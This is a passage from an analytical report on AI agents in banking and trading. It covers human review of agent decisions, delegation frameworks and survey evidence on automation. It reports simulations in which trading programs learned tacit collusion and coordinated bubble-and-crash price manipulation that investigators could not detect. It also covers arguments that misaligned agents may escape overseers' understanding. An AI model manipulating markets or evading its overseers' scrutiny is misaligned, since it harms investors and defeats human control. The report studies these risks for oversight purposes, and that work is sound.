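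Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that the programs learned to avoid aggressive trading, and so made higher profits than they would have by competing, "without agreement, communication, or intent". When there was little random trading by others, each program could infer from the price whether a rival had traded aggressively and would respond by doing the same, so trading aggressively first was unprofitable. When there was a lot of random trading, the programs learned to avoid aggressive trades after unlucky results, and rarely tried them again to discover that they would have been profitable.

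In a later simulation, the programs could plan for how a trade would change the market later, and they learned to manipulate prices. Goldstein (2026) describes how they bought aggressively together to create a bubble, then sold together, causing something like a crash. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the losers are investors who buy because prices have risen, and the traders who might bet against the bubble have limited means to do so. Again, the programs exchanged no messages, so an investigator would find no agreement between them.

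Brown (2025) criticized the first study in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, arguing that collusion without agreement or intent is a contradiction. This is a fair objection to the word "collusion", and it may matter in court, but the programs' restrained trading still harmed the simulated market by making it less liquid and its prices less informative.

The limits of the model are a more serious objection. Yang (2025) points out in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that the first study's programs play a stylised trading game that repeats for ever, and that the results describe their behaviour once learning has settled. Real markets may change before that happens. The bubbles also depend on a small group of informed speculators and a supply of investors who chase rising prices. Goldstein defends simulation by arguing that the mathematics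 is intractable and data on real trading programs is scarce. That is a good reason to run simulations, but they can only show that an outcome is possible and don't measure how often it happens.

AI agents built on language models may behave quite differently from the Wharton programs, which used Q-learning. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had both kinds of system act as simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw from a fund. The Q-learning investors all withdrew, even when the fund's prospects were good, because early losses had taught them to avoid staying. The language models never withdrew when prospects were good, but in middling conditions their decisions varied from one model to another and were hard to predict. A bank therefore cannot assume that its language-model agent would collude as the Wharton programs did,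 or that it would be harmless.

Some evidence from real markets suggests that AI makes investors more alike. The Straits Times reported that Meng and Chen, at New York University, examined nearly a million fund holdings and found that portfolios had become more similar as AI use spread, especially among heavier users, though other causes could have contributed. In November 2026, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading agents could collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

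An Agent Reliability Profile would probably miss this risk. It covers agents that send each other messages or delegate tasks, whereas the Wharton programs affected each other only through prices. A firm could test many copies of its own agent together in a simulated market, but it does not have its competitors' agents, so a supervisor or an independent laboratory would have to collect agents from several firms and run them in the same market.

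## What does human approval add, and when is it worth its cost?

Even careful testing misses some of an agent's errors, so many firms have a person approve what the agent proposes. That person makes the final decision on a loan or payment, but how much control they have depends on what they find out before approving it.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who has the right to reject a proposal but knows too little to judge it will usually accept it, so the subordinate who wrote it has the real authority.

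An agent's effective autonomy is its real authority expressed as a share of outcomes. Let $d$ be the share of cases the agent may settle alone, and $s$ the share of the remaining cases that a person properly examines. Then

$$A_{\text{eff}} = d + (1 - d)(1 - s)$$

If a bank's agent settles 900 of 1,000 loan requests alone and sends the other 100 to officers who properly examine only 40, the agent effectively decides 960. Its effective autonomy is 96%, although its formal authority covers only 90%.

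Aghion and Tirole's model also explains why officers stop reading. Let $p$ be the probability that an officer learns enough to judge a file, $q$ the probability that the agent finds a workable proposal, and $\alpha$ the probability that this proposal is the one the bank would want. The best decision is worth $B$ to the bank, and the officer's effort costs $g(p)$. The bank's expected gain is

$$u = pB + (1 - p)\,q\,\alpha B - g(p)$$

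An informed officer secures $B$. An uninformed officer signs whatever the agent proposes, which is worth $\alpha B$ on average. Raising $p$ therefore gains the officer $B(1 - \alpha q)$ per unit. If the agent always has a proposal, this gain is 40% of $B$ when 60% of the proposals are right, but only 2% when 98% are right. The officer then has one-twentieth as much incentive to study the file.

In Aghion and Tirole's account, a subordinate also gains real authority when the superior is overloaded, the decision is urgent, or the subordinate has a good reputation. All three conditions hold when an officer has to clear eighty files by Friday and the files come from an agent that has been right for months.

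Aghion and Tirole's main argument for giving up formal authority, that subordinates work harder when their boss is less likely to overrule them, doesn't apply to software. A credit agent doesn't put in less effort because an officer rejects its memoranda, so the case for removing the officer has to rest on what reviewing costs and how well officers do it.

### Reviewers who follow bad advice

Dell'Acqua (2022) tested the prediction about effort in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job applications with help from an algorithm. Recruiters with a better algorithm put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with a worse one, who stayed alert.

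*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports a later experiment in which some management consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked with GPT-4 and others worked without it. Most of the tasks suited the model, but the researchers expected it to mislead consultants on one, which was to decide which brand a company should invest in by combining a spreadsheet with interview notes. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get this task right than those without it. Today's models would probably solve the problem, but every model gets some tasks wrong, and a reviewer has to recognise those tasks.

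The closest evidence on lending comes from *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025). In the study, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between candidates for jobs or loans with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair. Both groups were equally likely to follow the advice, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the advice.

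This is a problem for a bank that relies on officers to catch unfair refusals. But unfairness is unusually hard to catch in a single file, because each refusal may look reasonable until someone compares it with the others. Officers should find it easier to spot an invented bank statement.

The procedure for disagreeing also affects how many errors reviewers catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,784 people to different versions of a task checking AI-suggested labels. Those who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. A bank that lets officers accept an agent's loan proposal with one click but requires a written justification for rejecting it should therefore expect officers to report fewer of the agent's mistakes. The study also found that participants who were sceptical of AI caught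 errors more reliably than those who favoured it.

### Reviewers who overrule good advice

An attentive reviewer can also make things worse. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers who overruled the test more often made worse hires on average, even when choosing from similar applicants. Many of these managers were probably biased or mistaken, rather than acting on something the test had missed.

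Advice can also change people's priorities. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) had 2,140 members of the public decide simulated cases, including applications for government loans, with or without a computer's estimate of the risk. The estimates improved people's predictions but also made those deciding on loans more averse to risk, which reduced lending by 8.3%. A loan officer who sees a default probability on every file may likewise refuse loans that the bank's own policy would allow, though loan officers might be less easily swayed than the study's participants.

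Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were largest in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In most of these experiments, the AI advised a person who then decided, which differs from asking a person to approve a finished proposal. Still, the pattern suggests that review may lose its value as agents improve.

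### Reviewers with private information

Loan officers sometimes have information the agent lacks. Suppose the officer handling the bakery's £40,000 request has heard that the landlord plans to redevelop the building. The bank statements would not show this, and it matters more than the £3,000 oven repair.

*Machine + man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) tested whether such information improves lending, in a field experiment with firms that extend credit to other businesses. All the lenders had a machine-generated credit assessment, and a randomly chosen group could also adjust it with a slider. The adjustments improved lending decisions, especially where the model had little information about the borrower. The slider let lenders add what they knew without discarding the model's assessment, whereas an officer reviewing a finished memorandum can only approve or reject it. The experiment also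 predates agents that can email a borrower for more documents. That ability narrows the officer's advantage but does not remove it.

People can sometimes recognise a faulty score without being told about the fault. A child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania used an algorithm to score the risk in each call, and for a time a technical error made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) report in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had the caller's account and could look up records themselves.

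These findings conflict less than they seem to, because reviewers differ widely. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking details. If loan officers vary as much, a bank should find out which of them improve the agent's decisions, because a rule requiring "human approval" treats them all alike.

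### A break-even rule

A bank can put these effects into one calculation. As in the intervention rate, $e$ is the agent's error rate and $c$ the share of errors that the reviewer catches. If each error costs $L$, review prevents an average loss of $e \times c \times L$ per file. The other $1 - e$ of the agent's outputs are correct. If the reviewer wrongly overrules a share $f$ of those, at a cost of $M$ each time, review does $(1 - e) \times f \times M$ of damage per file. Approval pays when the difference is greater than $k$, the cost of one review:

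$$e\,c\,L - (1 - e)\,f\,M > k$$

Suppose the agent gets 2% of files wrong, and officers catch half of those errors and never overrule a correct output. Each review takes half an hour of an officer's time at £40 an hour, so it costs the bank £20. If an error costs £10,000, review saves an average of £100 per file, well above its cost. If an error costs £1,000, review saves only £10 per file, so the bank loses an average of £10 on each file it checks.

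Wrongful overruling quickly changes the result, because correct files outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. In 1,000 files, an officer who catches half of the 20 errors corrects 10. If the same officer also overrules 1% of the 980 correct files, that spoils nearly 10 others. Rearranging the inequality gives the smallest loss per error at which review is worthwhile:

$$L^* = \frac{k + (1 - e)\,f\,M}{e\,c}$$

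The table below uses a £20 review and assumes that overruling a correct output costs £2,000.

| Agent's error rate | Share of errors caught | Correct outputs overruled | Review pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | None | £2,000 |
| 2% | 50% | 1% | £3,960 |
| 2% | 20% | None | £5,000 |
| 0.2% | 50% | None | £20,000 |
| 0.2% | 20% | 1% | £99,900 |

A bank that starts in the first row and improves its agent could end up nearer the last row than the fourth, because people get worse at finding errors as errors become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a credit file is a different task, but a bank should not assume that $c$ stays at 50% as $e$ falls.

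Review is also expensive. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times article by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate for a bank's customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the agent's variable running costs, compared with 20 to 25% for the language model. This suggests that halving the number of reviews could save a bank more than getting the model for free. However, this is one estimate for one kind of agent, and credit files may need longer reviews.

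A bank can have officers review only the files that are hardest for the agent. Suppose an error costs £1,000 and the agent picks out the hardest 100 of 1,000 files, which contain 15 of the 20 errors. If a review costs £20 per file and officers catch half the errors in the files they review, reviewing those 100 saves £7,500 on average and costs £2,000. Reviewing all 1,000 would save £10,000 and cost £20,000. The gain depends on how well the agent identifies its difficult files, so the bank would still need to check a random sample of the rest.

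A firm can also vary the depth of review. Suppose a quick look costs £5 and catches 20% of errors, while a full review costs £20 and catches 50%. With a 2% error rate and a loss of £2,000 per error, the quick look saves £3 per file after its cost, and the full review only breaks even. At £10,000 per error, the quick look saves £35 and the full review £80. Signing without reading may cost only £1, but it catches no errors.

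### What the rule leaves out

The calculation uses an average loss, which a bank can badly underestimate if a few errors are disastrous. Take an agent that prepares payments. A typical error costs £1,000, but one error in 5,000 costs £20 million. The true average is about £5,000, so a review that catches half the errors, at an error rate of 2%, saves £50 per payment. But 10,000 payments would contain only about 200 errors, and the chance that none of those is a disaster is

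$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{5{,}000}\right)^{200} \approx 96\%$$

The bank would then most likely estimate the loss per error at £1,000 and stop reviewing payments. Even the correct average would be a poor guide for a small bank, because the £20 million loss would put it out of business before later savings could make up for it. Capping the size of each payment may limit this risk more cheaply than having an officer read everything, provided the bank also caps the total.

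The rule also treats each error separately, so it undervalues finding the first one. If the agent has started to misread a new format of bank statement, one officer who notices can lead the bank to correct the fault in every later file. The bank gets most of this benefit from reviewing only a sample of files.

Deciding whose losses to count in $L$ is a moral and legal question. Wrongly refusing a loan might cost the bank £1,000 in lost interest and the applicant another £5,000. With the original error and catch rates, review saves the bank £10 per file, which doesn't justify the £20 cost, but it saves the bank and applicant £60 between them. The law can also require a person to take a meaningful part in some decisions, however small the financial saving.

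Of the omitted factors, the effect on human skill is the hardest to quantify. Sisodia describes an "AI apprenticeship paradox", in which the junior staff who gain most from AI assistance are often those who would otherwise learn by doing the tasks it takes over. An officer who has never built an affordability calculation will struggle to spot errors in the agent's.

Some evidence for this comes from *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), a study in which some Turkish high-school students had access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chat interface solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without AI, but did 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version designed as a tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, largely avoided this harm.

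Experienced people may lose skills as well. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the system, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after its introduction. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use the system, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed.

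At a bank, $c$ falls as officers lose skill. If $c$ fell from 50% to 30%, the smallest loss worth reviewing would rise from £2,000 to about £3,300, and officers would be worse at the large, unusual cases that the bank still sent them. Sisodia proposes, but has not tested, a training exercise in which staff work without AI, then with it, then inspect an output that contains planted errors and defend their reasoning. The bank could also use the planted errors to estimate $c$ directly, which it cannot do from its ordinary approval records.

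### The Decision Delegation Matrix

A bank seldom knows all the numbers the break-even rule requires. Sisodia's Decision Delegation Matrix replaces them with two judgements: how serious and hard to reverse a decision is, and how well someone can verify it independently.

| | Weak independent verification | Strong independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Serious or hard to reverse | *Human-owned*: people decide, and AI mainly finds and reworks information or explores scenarios | *Co-decision*: AI may recommend or prepare an action, but a person must sign it off, with sources and an audit trail |
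| Less serious or easier to reverse | *Assist or experiment*: people check the output before using it | *Bounded execution*: AI may carry out selected actions within limits, with fixed checks, monitoring and a way to undo them |

The most useful distinction in the matrix is between owning a decision and approving one. When an agent's proposal is hard to verify, an officer's approval adds little. It makes more sense for the officer to decide independently and use the agent to gather the documents. The experiments on deference support this, because reviewers often make mistakes when they start from someone else's answer.

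Different parts of the bakery's loan decision belong in different cells of the matrix. The bank can verify the £1,150 monthly surplus against its own account records, which points to co-decision. Nobody can verify for years whether a new oven will save £250 a month in repairs, which suggests that the officer should be responsible for that judgement. A bank would do better to place each step in the matrix separately than to place the loan as a whole.

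The matrix also combines seriousness and reversibility in one row label, which makes some actions hard to classify. A £5 payment to a stranger is trivial but may be impossible to recover. Freezing a company's account for an hour is easy to reverse but could make the company miss its payroll.

The matrix and the break-even rule can also give different answers. Suppose an automatic check against account records removes 95% of the agent's errors, cutting the error rate from 2% to 0.1%. With losses of £10,000 per error, an officer who catches half of the remaining errors saves only £5 per file. Under the break-even rule, the bank would remove the officer, but the matrix would still require sign-off because the decision is serious. Keeping the sign-off is sensible while the bank is unsure about rare losses or whether its check works. Once it has good evidence on both, requiring a signature for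 every loan would be hard to justify on financial grounds alone.

Sisodia presents the matrix as a synthesis of existing evidence, not a regulatory standard. One research question Sisodia leaves open is whether measures of seriousness, reversibility and verification predict safe use.

### Agents as a principal–agent problem

In economics, an agent is anyone who carries out a task for a principal. Jonathan Hall applied this idea to AI in *Principals and Agents*, the November 2026 speech, published by the Bank of England, in which he warned about collusion.

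According to Legal 500, Hall used three case studies to argue that AI agents may bring a "new age of delegation", but that neither delegation nor misalignment between principals and agents is new. Hall stressed governance, transparency, accountability and agents' compliance with existing regulations, and did not call for new ones. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the misalignment is a low $\alpha$, meaning the agent's preferred proposal is often not the one the principal would choose.

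Some solutions to this problem are old, and they have rarely involved approving every action. Ravi Menon, a former head of Singapore's central bank, made this point about wealth management in The Business Times' *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (2026). A family office that hires an outside manager sets boundaries beforehand instead of approving every trade, and Menon saw no reason to give an AI agent looser boundaries than an experienced portfolio manager gets. He would give agents more autonomy step by step as their record justified it, but never standing access to anything where they could do irreversible damage.

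Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that overseeing AI agents differs from the usual principal–agent problem. In the usual problem, the agent has information that the principal lacks, but both understand the world in similar terms. An AI agent may follow a decision rule that people cannot translate into their own concepts at all, which Brunnermeier calls "asymmetric understanding". Because agents can learn how people respond but people cannot reliably anticipate the agents, a misaligned agent may go undetected.

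If Brunnermeier is right, a reviewer's extra effort would help less than Aghion and Tirole's model implies, because studying the file would not reveal why the agent made its proposal. A good record would also be weaker evidence, since the principal could not tell which new conditions would change the agent's behavior. This seems more worrying for trading than for lending. A loan officer can read an invoice and see that it is for oven repairs without understanding a language model, but a trader may have no comparable document that shows whether an order makes sense.

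Approval has a further weakness in markets because the approver works for the firm. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Hall warned that the incentives of trading agents built on deep learning could diverge from the aims of regulators and the public good. Jakubowski reported that Hall's concerns in the 2026 speech included agents that amplify volatility or threaten the supply of liquidity, meaning traders' willingness to keep buying and selling. An agent that stops trading during a panic may be doing what its firm wants. A trader at the firm would probably approve that decision, even though the market would lose a buyer when it most needed one.

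Brunnermeier's proposals therefore address how the market is structured, not whether a human approves each trade. They include separate market segments that preserve a human fallback, which would work only if enough people still knew how to trade without an agent.

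## Has the deployment of agents increased the automation of financial decisions?

Keeping people as a fallback gets harder as they make fewer decisions themselves. It is hard to tell whether agents have already reduced the number of decisions people make, because software was approving loans and executing trades long before banks had agents. A bank could therefore deploy a hundred agents without taking any decisions away from its staff.

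### What would count as an increase

Automation has increased if machines settle a larger share of decisions without a person. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications a month. A scorecard settles 600 and officers decide the other 400, so machines settle 60%. If the bank then introduces an agent, the agent can affect this share in several ways.

- *It replaces a fixed rule.* The agent takes over 200 of the scorecard's applications. The bank's decisions may get better or worse, but machines still settle 60%.
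- *It replaces a person's judgement.* The agent also takes over 100 applications from the officers. Machines now settle 700, or 70%.
- *It assists a person.* The agent drafts memoranda for the 300 applications that officers still decide. The share stays at 70%, although the agent's effective autonomy rises if the officers stop reading.
- *It makes decisions that nobody made before.* The agent starts reviewing 1,000 existing overdrafts a month and adjusting their limits. Machines now settle 1,700 of 2,000 decisions, or 85%, but the officers still decide 300 applications.

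New decisions can therefore raise the share without taking anything away from people. Let $M$ be the existing decisions that machines settle, $H$ those that people make, and $N$ the new ones that only the agent makes. Then

$$A_{\text{existing}} = \frac{M}{M + H} = \frac{700}{1{,}000} = 70\%, \qquad A_{\text{all}} = \frac{M + N}{M + H + N} = \frac{1{,}700}{2{,}000} = 85\%$$

The 70% figure is the better measure of whether agents are displacing human judgement, and the 85% figure of how often customers receive a decision that no person has considered.

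An agent can also reduce automation. A fixed affordability test would have refused the bakery automatically, but the agent sent the bakery's application to an officer. If the agent sent officers 50 of the scorecard's refusals each month, the share of applications decided automatically would fall by five percentage points.

Telling these cases apart requires knowing who or what made each decision before the firm deployed an agent, and who or what makes it now. Most published figures are only counts of the firms that have agents.

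### British firms in 2026

The Bank of England and FCA survey of October 2026 is more useful than most because it covered autonomy as well as deployment. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, which included the questions on agents. DIGIT reports that 80% of those 105 firms had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

| Type of agent in use | Share of the 105 firms | Approximate number of firms |
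|---|---|---|
| Decision support | 80% | 84 |
| Constrained execution | 46% | 48 |
| Conditional autonomy | 22% | 23 |
| Broad autonomy | 2% | 2 |

The shares add up to 150% because a firm can have several types of agent. The share of firms using agents for decision support is the same as the share with any agents, so nearly every firm that has agents uses some of them to assist people, which does not by itself increase automation.

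The 48 or so firms with constrained execution are more likely to have increased the automation of financial decisions, since their agents carry out actions within predefined rules. But an agent that files incoming documents may have taken over this task from a clerk or from an older program, and the survey figures don't show which.

Few of these actions seem to be high-stakes decisions. At most 9% of firms used or planned to use agents for any one of trades, payments or customer outcomes. Even if no firm did more than one of these, that would be at most 27% of firms, so at least 19% must have agents that take only other kinds of action. The most widely deployed agents were for coding and office productivity.

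Agents may next take over work from people in customer communication. Sixteen per cent of firms used agents to automate customer communications, and 34% either did so or planned to. Some of these messages will be trivial, but wrongly telling a customer that the bank won't pay a claim could do as much harm as a formal refusal.

The main weakness of these figures is that they count firms rather than decisions. The ten respondents with the most AI systems had 43% of the survey's systems and 62% of those that firms rated highly material, according to Lewis Silkin. If one of the two firms with broadly autonomous agents is a very large bank, its agents could make more decisions than those of all the other firms combined, but if both firms are small, their agents hardly affect the total.

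Two firms are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if the 105 had been a random sample, the result would be consistent with a true share between about 0.2% and 7%.

The low share may partly reflect caution inside firms. At roundtables in late 2025, participants told the Bank of England that their firms' risk functions were wary of AI and might be delaying deployment (*Summary of AI roundtables*, 2026). They disagreed about whether this was the right amount of caution. Several also thought that firms could no longer approve complex models by tracing how inputs lead to outputs, and would have to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits. If risk functions accept that approach, firms could grant the same agents more autonomy.

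### Why the 2024 figure is not a baseline

The regulators' previous survey, in 2024, collected descriptions of AI use cases from 118 firms. A use case is one application of AI, such as scoring transactions for fraud. The Bank of England reported that 55% of use cases involved some automated decision-making and that 2% were fully autonomous.

The 2% in the 2024 report is a share of use cases, while the 2% in the 2026 survey is a share of firms, so the match does not mean that autonomy stayed the same while agents spread. For example, if 100 firms have ten use cases each and 2% of all use cases are fully autonomous, those 20 use cases could belong to anywhere from 2% to 20% of the firms. A chart caption in the 2024 report refers to a percentage of firms, but the text counts use cases.

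The two figures also cover different technology, since the 2024 survey included every kind of AI and the 2026 figure covers only agents. The most common kind in 2024 was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and accounted for 32% of use cases. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, accounted for only 17%. Much of the automated decision-making in 2024 therefore probably came from conventional models. A lender whose decision-tree model approved every loan on its own would have raised the 2024 figure but would not affect the 2026 one.

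The 55% figure shows that firms had at least partly automated many decisions before agents were common, but not that machines settled most of them. The report describes 24% of the automated use cases as semi-autonomous, meaning that they could make a range of decisions but were designed to involve a person in critical or ambiguous ones. Taken literally, that is about 13% of all use cases.

Comparing two surveys could give the wrong answer even if both counted use cases. Generative AI made up 56% of reported systems in 2026, and many of these write or summarise text. If a firm with ten AI systems, five of which automate decisions, adds ten writing assistants, the automated share of its systems falls from 50% to 25%, even though the five automated systems make as many decisions as before.

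### How much the answer depends on the survey

Outside Britain, estimates of how many firms have agents differ widely. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. It counted 52% as adopting agents, made up of 29% that were only piloting them and 23% that had gone further. The adoption rate was 57% among fintechs (technology-based financial companies) and 45% among traditional institutions.

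Two 2026 surveys in Hong Kong found different rates of agent use. The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), which regulates the city's securities firms, surveyed 20 large financial groups in July and August and found that 30% were using agents and 25% were piloting them, according to The Standard's *SFC to offer additional guidance on agentic AI adoption* (2026). The Hong Kong Institute for Monetary and Financial Research collected its data between January and July and found that only 13% of institutions had implemented agents, though another 56% planned to, as Zhou (2026) reports in *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc*. The SFC's figure may be higher because its survey was later and covered only large groups, which might answer yes if only one department used an agent. Its sample was also small, so each group accounts for five percentage points.

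The surveys differ most on autonomy. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. This implies that 58% of firms have autonomous agents, compared with 2% of the British respondents. Most of the difference probably comes from how the surveys define autonomy. If an agent that acts within fixed rules counts as autonomous, at least 46% of the British firms have one too.

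FT Longitude, a research company owned by the Financial Times, worked with the software companies SAS and Microsoft to survey 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. IT-Online reports that 41% said their banks used agents in decision-making.

| Survey | Respondents | Share with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA, in DIGIT | 105 firms in the UK | 80% have deployed them |
| Cloud Security Alliance, in CIO Dive | Financial services firms | 62% have deployed them |
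| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | 352 firms worldwide | 52%, including 29% piloting |
| FT Longitude, in IT-Online | 300 banking leaders | 41% use them in decision-making |
| SFC, in The Standard | 20 large groups in Hong Kong | 30% use them and 25% are piloting |
| Hong Kong Institute, in Zhou | Financial institutions in Hong Kong | 13% have implemented them and 56% plan to |

In late 2025, the research firm Gartner predicted that 40% of financial firms would be using agents by the end of 2026 (*Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, The Star, 2025). The adoption figures in the table range from a third of that share to double it. This spread supports *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026), which advises treating claims of AI adoption sceptically because firms have no clear definition of adoption and no good way to measure the return.

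How firms use agents is a better clue to automation than how many firms have them. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* reports that the Hong Kong groups mainly used agents to retrieve information, draft text, write software and run operational workflows, along with some trading-related activities. In the Cambridge survey, four of the five most common uses of AI in general were in the back office. In both cases, most of this work supports decisions or has little to do with them.

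### Lending

High-stakes automation seems furthest advanced in lending, but agents may have had little to do with it. In the FT Longitude survey, 299 of the 300 banks used AI of some kind in credit and risk decisions. Only 10% of the leaders said AI made such decisions autonomously at scale. A quarter expected it to do so within two years, and 76% by 2031.

The 10% figure includes conventional predictive models, so the share of banks where agents decide credit at scale could be much lower. The forecasts are even weaker evidence. SAS sells risk software and Microsoft sells AI, so both would benefit if banks believed their competitors were about to automate. Bank leaders may also be too optimistic about their own projects.

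Readers could easily mistake conventional automation at the Canadian bank Tangerine for the work of agents. Its head of credit risk told FT Longitude that more than 90% of decisions in areas such as retail credit were AI-based, with very little human involvement. They attributed this to AI in general, not to agents. The bank deliberately kept people involved in high-risk portfolios. Tangerine started using AI in lending decisions in 2023, but it is unclear what the AI replaced. If a simpler scorecard was already approving those loans, automation may hardly have increased.

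Elsewhere, banks mostly describe their AI as help for employees. They use it to speed up the underwriting of commercial loans, according to the Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Hiring Dilemma*. Citigroup says the agent it developed with Google for wealthy clients will supplement its advisers. The same article describes Felix, an agent from the start-up Rogo that investment bankers use. Rogo's chief executive said Felix drafted a 24-page deal presentation in 25 minutes, a job that would normally have taken days.

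Speed like this could increase an agent's effective autonomy even if a person still signs everything. If an agent drafts the memoranda and the bank raises an officer's workload from eight loan files a day to 32, the officer has 15 minutes for each file instead of an hour.

Staff numbers are only weak evidence of whether agents have automated more financial decisions. In a survey by IntraFi, which provides deposit services to banks, more than two-thirds of banking executives expected AI to have little effect on staffing over three years. This is some evidence that agents are not about to take over most decisions, but a bank could also automate decisions and give its staff other work. Standard Chartered expects to cut more than 15% of its back-office roles over four years because of AI, but not all of those roles involve decisions.

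### Trading and investment

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a Financial Times report summarised in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). This presumably refers to newer AI systems, since conventional algorithms have executed trades for decades. Trading is therefore highly automated, but very little of that automation can be attributed to agents.

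Good test results have not been enough to change this. Strategists at JPMorgan built eight agents that classified the economy by growth and inflation, then decided how much to hold in stocks and bonds. They tested the agents on data from the past two decades. NDTV Profit's *JPMorgan Builds AI Agents That Beat 60/40 Model in Backtests* reports that the best agent earned 0.7 percentage points a year more than a portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds, with less volatility. All eight beat that portfolio after adjusting for risk, and also beat the bank's own rules-based model.

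The strategists were nevertheless "wary to hand off asset allocation decision-making to an agent". They had good reason, because the language models behind the agents had probably been trained on text written after many of the events in the test. A model trained on accounts of the 2008 crash can avoid stocks in 2008 without any skill at forecasting. They warned against accepting such answers uncritically.

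If JPMorgan adopted such an agent, the effect on automation would depend on how the bank uses its rules-based model today. If people read the model's output before deciding, the agent would give them better advice, but they would still decide. If some portfolios follow the model automatically, the agent would replace the model in decisions that are already automated. Automation would increase only if the agent also took over decisions that people make now.

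### Payments

Agents have begun to make real payments, but only in small numbers. Santander (2026) announced in March that an agent had completed a payment through the bank's live systems using Agent Pay, a Mastercard service. The bank ran the test in a controlled environment and set the agent's limits beforehand. Santander called this Europe's first such payment, while The Paypers' *Santander and Mastercard complete Europe agentic payment* calls it one of the first and notes that it was not a commercial rollout.

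In June, Mastercard (2026) announced Ukraine's first agent payment, with PrivatBank. Around the same time, ING, Worldline and Mastercard completed an agent payment on live systems in the Netherlands, according to the Romanian site BankingNews. The agent only assisted with the Dutch payment, since it started the process but the customer gave the final approval. Legal 500 reports that several firms are also piloting agent payments in the FCA's AI Lab.

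These pilots show that an agent can make a payment through a bank's ordinary systems, but they have no measurable effect on the share of payments that machines make. Standing orders, which pay a fixed amount on a fixed date, have also long moved money without anyone approving each payment. An agent that took over a customer's standing orders would be replacing a rule that already makes those payments automatically.

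JPMorgan's Smart Cash may increase automation in a different way, by making decisions that few customers make for themselves. The tool, which the bank is piloting, forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to wherever it earns the most, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). BankingNews observes that people check interest rates only occasionally and put off moving their money, whereas an agent can compare offers continuously. It cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that households worldwide keep about $23 trillion in current accounts that pay very little interest. If agents moved 5 to 10% of that, banks' profits from deposits could fall by 20% or more.

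The number of automated decisions is almost arbitrary because it depends on what counts as a decision. For example, a customer who used to review their savings twice a year might now have an agent that checks rates every day and nearly always leaves the money where it is. If every check counts, machines now make over 99% of the customer's savings decisions. If only transfers count, and the agent makes four a year, it makes four decisions where the customer used to make at most two. The amount of money moved without anyone's approval would be a better measure.

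Some of the growth may also be in agents that banks do not run, whose decisions a survey of banks would miss. Personal agents can cancel subscriptions and use credit cards for their owners, and Meta's agent, Muse, topped the app download charts in September 2026. For now, JPMorgan blocks outside agents from acting in its retail customers' accounts. The agents can read some data, such as balances, through companies that connect accounts to other apps, but they cannot send money or pay bills.

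### What the evidence can say about cause

Agents seem so far to have automated some routine work but very few high-stakes decisions. This is a judgement based on surveys of who has agents and what the agents do. None of the surveys or pilots described here isolates the effect of agents on the share of decisions made without a person.

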